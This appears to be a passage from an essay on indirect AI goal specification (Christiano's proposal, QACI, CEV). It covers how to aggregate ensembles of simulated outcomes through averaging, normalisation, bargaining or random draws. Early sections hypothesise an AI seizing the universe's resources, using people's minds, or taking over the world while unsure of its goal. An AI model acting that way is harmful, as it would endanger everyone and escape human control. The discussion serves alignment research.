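Practice on examples with known answers doesn't remove this kind of uncertainty. Anyone can produce as many examples as they like by creating files and hashing them, but the best efficient predictor would still do no better than chance at recovering the files from their hashes. Christiano made the same point about trained models in general, which can be optimal without being accurate.

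### Spending the universe to learn the goal

An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to compute more of it. One early reader of Christiano's proposal worried that although the AI in principle only has to reason about the simulation, in practice it might consume the universe to run it. Another added that the AI might find people's minds convenient to use for this.

Suppose one of two plans has a utility of 1 and the other has a utility of 0, and the agent is 60% confident that the first plan is the better one. If it acts immediately, its expected utility is 0.6. Suppose also that it could find out which plan is better by using a tenth of all available resources, and that utility is proportional to what remains. Computing before acting then has an expected utility of 0.9, so the agent computes before it acts. If it had started out 95% confident, it would have acted immediately.

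The incentive is strongest when the output resembles a hash. If a hundred plans seem equally likely to be the right one, acting immediately is worth only 0.01, so the agent would give up almost 99% of all resources to learn the answer. Chaos can make this worse, because a partial run may reveal little about the final state, and the agent may have to complete nearly the whole computation to learn more.

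If the computation is impossible to run in full, as it is for Christiano's unlimited computer, an agent achieves nothing by devoting resources to running it. The agent might still gather resources in case they proved useful later. QACI has the AI output one action and halt, which limits the resources the AI itself can use, but that action could be a plan to build a much larger computer.

One reader responded to the worry about destruction by arguing that an AI clever enough to see that it should take over the world would probably also see that it should avoid harming anyone in the process. The numbers in the table support this if the agent already expects every likely view to condemn the harm, but an agent at an early stage may not know this. Another reader suggested calling a system "eventually-Friendly AI" if it would have good values once it had worked them out. Such a system might do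 great damage before then, or never finish working them out.

In the discussion of *The formal goal is a pointer*, a reader raised the same problem, asking how an AI could be confident enough to do useful things and still avoid a catastrophic mistake before it fully understood its goal. The author thought an AI was less likely to make such a mistake than a powerful human, because evolution had made people overconfident, but was unwilling to risk the universe on that. The author suggested adapting the Hippocratic principle, a proposed rule that an AI should avoid making things worse by its user's own standards. The existing rule refers directly to a person's values and beliefs. QACI is designed to avoid such references, and nobody in the discussion had a version of the rule that would work for it.

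## Can a distribution over outcomes stand in for a single outcome?

An agent that cannot compute its goal can hedge between several possible answers, but its goal is still whatever the simulation would output, which may depend on the exact second when technicians scanned someone's brain. The timing of the scan could matter less if the goal were defined by an ensemble, meaning many runs from slightly different starting states, instead of a single run. The goal would still be definite if the specification fixed the ensemble, the laws of the simulation and a rule for combining the outputs.

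The percentages would then describe the share of runs with each output, rather than an agent's ignorance about one run. If 60% of the runs have one output, even an agent with unlimited computing power would have to combine that output with the outputs of the other 40%.

### Three kinds of readout

Some readouts are the same in nearly every run. Mercury survives the next 5 billion years in about 99% of simulations, and a simulated community would probably condemn torture just as reliably. In these cases an ensemble usually leads to the same goal as a single run, and its main benefit is to show that the choice of run hardly mattered.

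Other readouts vary between runs but have a stable distribution. Whether the 1,000th iterate of the logistic map exceeds 1/2 can depend on the 301st decimal place of the starting value. But if we spread the starting values evenly over a narrow interval and carry enough digits, about half of them lead to a value above 1/2, even if we make the interval a thousand times narrower. The distribution is much less arbitrary than any one run, although whoever defines the goal still has to decide what the agent should do when the runs split evenly.

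In the remaining cases, the distribution itself depends on the numerics or on the chosen ensemble. For example, the simulations that used heliocentric coordinates with six-day steps underestimated the risk to Mercury. An author can remove the dependence on the numerics by specifying the exact equations, because the true distribution is then a mathematical fact and a program that gets it wrong is faulty. But more computing can't settle which ensemble to use. Mercury is more likely to be lost in an ensemble that includes passing stars, and the author has to decide whether to include them.

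### Acting where the runs agree

A goal might not need the whole distribution. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes become unpredictable, intractable or random, such as a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. He counts the uncertainty as spread whether it comes from quantum randomness, unknown facts or a calculation too long to carry out, so the term covers both variation between runs and ignorance about a single run.

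Where humanity's future choices could vary widely, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. The Alignment Forum quotes him as saying that if there are several attractors, the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself", where "satisficing" means good enough. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* says that if people's extrapolated wishes agree that an AI should not destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the destruction and leave the toppings alone.

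Spread, like distance, counts more against doing something than against preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky doubts this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but thinks it probably would justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

This advice works well when waiting is possible. Real history then settles the question. It is also full of accidents, but at least the people affected make the decision. Some choices can't be delayed, though. Arbital imagines bringing juice to two people when you can carry only one kind. If no juice pleases both, it suggests one that the first person likes and the second doesn't mind, with something like a coin toss to decide who gets their preference. An AI that has to act on a divided ensemble needs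 a similar rule.

### Averaging the answers

Leake and Persson's formula for QACI already combines many possible universes and replies, so it produces a distribution over scoring functions. It also rescales the weights so that a possible location of the question does not lose influence just because its reply is hard to find.

A final step turns this distribution into one scoring function. Leake and Persson suggest either a weighted average or a bargaining method called Rose, and say they are unsure about both. Rose is meant to limit what the people behind one scoring function can gain by threatening the interests of others.

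To see what averaging does, suppose an ensemble contains two kinds of simulated community, which give these utilities to three options:

| Option | 60% of runs | 40% of runs | Average | Average if the 40% multiply their scores by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.22 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 4 |

Averaging selects B, although no community ranks it first. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) use the same three options to study someone unsure which of two moral theories is correct, which is mathematically the same problem.

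Averaging also makes the choice less sensitive to accidents. B has the highest average as long as the share of communities that prefer A is between 30% and 70%, so small changes within that range don't affect the choice. If the goal came from a single run, a scan taken a second later could change the choice from A to C.

In the last column, the average selects C because the communities in the 40% happen to use larger numbers. But multiplying a community's scores by 10 doesn't change any of its preferences, even between gambles, because utility has no natural unit. QACI limits scores to between 0 and 1, which only partly solves this. A cautious group might keep all its scores between 0.4 and 0.6, while another uses the full range and has five times as much influence. People who know their scores will be averaged also have a reason to exaggerate.

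### Putting the scores on one scale

A normalisation rule rescales each community's scores before they are averaged. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares several such rules by how well they give every theory an "equal say". Range normalisation sets each community's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1. Variance normalisation gives every community's scores the same variance, which is their average squared distance from their mean. In the three-option example, either rule cancels the factor of 10 and selects B.

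The rules differ when some functions divide all options into two groups and others make finer distinctions. In the paper's example, Sophie has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism with limits at ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confidence in an absolute rule against lying. Range normalisation treats one lie under the absolute rule as equal in badness to condemning ten billion people to lives of agony under utilitarianism. Sophie should then refuse to lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her confidence in the rule were only one in 100 million. In an ensemble, one community in 100 million could likewise decide the outcome.

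Variance normalisation reduces this effect. A function that divides the options equally between two scores has a range of two standard deviations. A function that puts one option in a million at each extreme and the rest in the middle has a range of about 1,400 standard deviations. Switching from range to variance normalisation therefore multiplies the second function's influence, relative to the first, by about 700.

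However, *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* checks five rules against four desirable properties, and only range normalisation has all four. Variance normalisation lacks two, including indifference to copies of an option. If we add 100 near-copies of A to the three options, variance normalisation gives the communities that prefer A about 17% more influence relative to the others. B still wins here, but in a closer contest the copies could change the result.

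A supporter of variance normalisation can answer this by fixing a weight for each option beforehand, so that copies share one weight. But then the goal also depends on those weights. QACI's actions are strings of bits, most of which are presumably gibberish. If every string had the same weight, the variance would mostly reflect how people scored gibberish.

Options that nobody would choose can also distort both rules. Suppose we add an option D, with utility 0 in the 60% of runs and −9 in the other 40%. No community prefers D to B. But D stretches the range of the second group's scores from 1 to 10, so after range normalisation their scores for A, B and C become 0.9, 0.97 and 1. The averages are now 0.96 for A and 0.81 for B, so A wins. Variance normalisation also selects A. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest calculating the scale only from options on the Pareto frontier, meaning those for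 which no alternative is better for one group without being worse for another. This excludes D, so B wins again.

Giving every simulated community equal influence may not be right. As *Statistical normalization methods* acknowledges, one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and some theories may have higher stakes than others. If a few communities discovered an enormous moral catastrophe that the others had missed, equal influence would hide how much was at stake. Without any rescaling, however, a community's influence could depend merely on the scale it used, such as scoring outcomes in tens rather than ones.

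### Bargaining between runs

Bargaining avoids the need for a common scale. The version that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt study, the asymmetric Nash solution, selects the option a that maximises

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the two groups' utilities, p₁ and p₂ are their shares of the ensemble, and d₁ and d₂ are what they would get if they failed to agree. If we take each group's worst score, 0, as the result of disagreement, the product is 0.7 for B and 0 for A and C. Multiplying the second group's scores by 10 multiplies every product by about 2.5, so B still wins.

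The outcome depends on the disagreement point, which is hard to choose because the simulated communities do not really negotiate. If failure to agree led to a random choice of one run, for instance, the groups could expect 0.6 and 0.4. If lotteries are allowed, the solution then becomes an 88% chance of B and a 12% chance of A, because the larger group has a stronger bargaining position. The unwanted option D can also change the result, since it lowers the second group's worst score to −9. An author can again prevent this by using only the worst scores on the Pareto frontier.

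Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that the bargaining solution depends on what counts as one decision. In their example, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally torn between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. If bargaining is applied to each choice separately, the solution is to toss a coin both times. If it is applied to both together, the solution follows each theory on the choice that matters more under that theory, so Jenny lets the two people die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. QACI largely avoids this problem because its AI makes only one choice.

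Another problem is that the Nash solution considers only each side's expected utility, so it can rate a gamble between two extreme outcomes as highly as a real compromise. In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred averaging with a suitable normalisation rule. The abstract of the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describes which approach is better as an open question.

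Threats are a separate concern. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes a family of bargaining methods in which payoffs depend on hypothetical contests between two coalitions, each trying to maximise its own utility minus the other's. A coalition can therefore gain from being able to hurt the other at little loss to itself. Rose is meant to reduce this advantage, but it can have more than one solution to the same bargaining problem. The specification would then also need a rule for choosing between them.

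### Drawing one run at random

Instead of combining the runs, the author could draw one at random and use its output as the goal. A random draw gives each group a chance in proportion to its share, and nobody gains by exaggerating their scores.

In the three-option example, the draw leads to A 60% of the time and to C 40%, but never to B. Before the draw, the two groups' expected utilities are 0.6 and 0.4, whereas B gives each group 0.7, so every community would prefer B to the draw. A supporter of the draw might accept this loss to avoid comparing utilities. But the agent has to compare them anyway if it can't compute the output of the chosen run. It then has to weight the possible outputs by their probabilities, and if the communities in the 40% use numbers ten times as large, it will still choose C.

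Dividing resources between the groups' preferred options is not always safer than a random draw. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find such division attractive for charitable giving but show how it can fail. In one example, a flood threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. One theory recommends blocking the giraffes' shaft, and the other the canaries'. Using half the bricks on each would kill every animal, the worst outcome under both theories. In another example, one theory favours funding fertility treatment and the other favours contraception. The two gifts would cancel out, whereas bed nets against malaria would do some good according to both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that the theories' imaginary representatives need to coordinate, so they develop a form of bargaining.

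### Which starts belong in the ensemble?

All these methods use each group's share of the runs, which can depend on how the author chooses the starting states. In the logistic map, this choice stops mattering once the ensemble has mixed, but it may never stop mattering in a system with several basins of attraction.

The effect can be large, as the equation dx/dt = x − x³ shows. Positive starting values lead to 1 and negative ones lead to −1. If the starting values are spread evenly between −0.001 and 0.001, half lead to each attractor. If we move the whole ensemble up by 0.0005, 75% lead to 1. Suppose the communities at 1 prefer A and those at −1 prefer C, with the same utilities as before. The shift then changes the choice with the highest average from B to A. In an ensemble ten times as wide, the same shift would raise the share that leads to 1 only from 50% to 52.5%, and B would still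 have the highest average.

A wider ensemble is therefore less sensitive to its exact position, but it includes starting states less like the original. For Christiano's simulated person, the author could include every scan consistent with the measurement errors, or hypothetical scans from every second of an hour or a year. A year might include an illness or a bereavement that changed the person's views. An ensemble of many different people would no longer describe what one person would conclude. The phrase "what this person would eventually conclude" does not specify which of these ensembles to use.

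QACI fixes its starting distribution by reading each starting tape as a binary number N and giving it a weight proportional to 1/(N + 1)². Two long tapes that differ only in the least significant digit have nearly the same weight, so neither of the histories they produce has much more influence than the other. But a universe's weight depends on which universal machine reads the tapes, because another machine might need a very different tape to produce the same universe.

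Yudkowsky expects some choices of this kind to be unavoidable. Different reasonable ways of starting the extrapolation might lead to different final definitions of what people want, and he notes that even a bird singing outside the programmers' window could affect their choice. He would accept any of several satisfactory results if it led to a good world. This is reasonable if all the likely results are good, but it doesn't help us choose an ensemble when some are not.

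### When a few runs decide the average

An ensemble can be accurate about nearly every run and still give the wrong average. Suppose 99.9% of communities score every option between 0 and 1, while the other 0.1% give option C a utility of 10,000. Those communities add 10 to C's average, so C wins. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have a 37% chance of including none of them, in which case another option would probably win.

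More runs would not correct a bias in the simulation. Suppose that Mercury's survival has a utility of 1, its loss has a utility of −1,000, and the chance of loss is 1%. The true average utility is about −9. A simulation in which Mercury always survives would give an average of 1 over any number of runs, even though its outcome is correct in 99% of cases.

With unbounded utilities, the average may not exist. In QACI, the weight of a world-state n steps ahead falls roughly as 1/n². If communities that took longer to answer reported utilities that grew in proportion to n, the terms of the average would shrink only about as fast as 1/n, and their sum would be infinite. QACI avoids this by limiting utilities to between 0 and 1. Runs with a total weight of 0.1% can then change the difference between two options' average utilities by at most 0.001.

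*Statistical normalization methods* gives an example in favour of limiting utilities. Someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism has a one-in-a-million belief that it is wrong to lie unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Without rescaling, this tiny belief would make it wrong for them to lie even to save billions of people. But a limit also has a drawback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite an argument by Nick Beckstead that any decision theory that avoids such "fanaticism" must be too timid, because it would sometimes have us turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the stakes to avoid an extremely small loss of probability.

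Bargaining may not prevent a small group from dominating either. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg considers a version of coherent extrapolated volition in which representatives negotiate as if a random vote would decide the outcome. If a few fanatics want to punish everyone else as severely as possible, the majority would agree to a lesser but still terrible punishment to avoid even a small chance of the worst one.

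Yudkowsky gives a simpler version of the argument in a note on the Arbital page. Suppose the majority values heaven at 1, nothing at 0 and hell at −100, and a 1% minority would choose hell for everyone else. If a random draw decided the outcome, the majority's expected utility would be 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, so it would do better to give the minority all the resources in return for a promise to do no harm. Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg that this is enough reason not to use a random draw as the disagreement point. The same could happen in an ensemble if 1% of the simulated communities became cruel.

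Cederborg proposes that an AI should ignore a preference about a particular person unless the preference expresses concern for that person's wellbeing or the person would approve of the AI using it. This removes the threat without taking away every minority's influence. Arbital suggests keeping some minority influence so that a small group who strongly oppose cruelty to animals can prevent it if most people have little to gain from it. A limit on scores would restrict that group as much as the fanatics.
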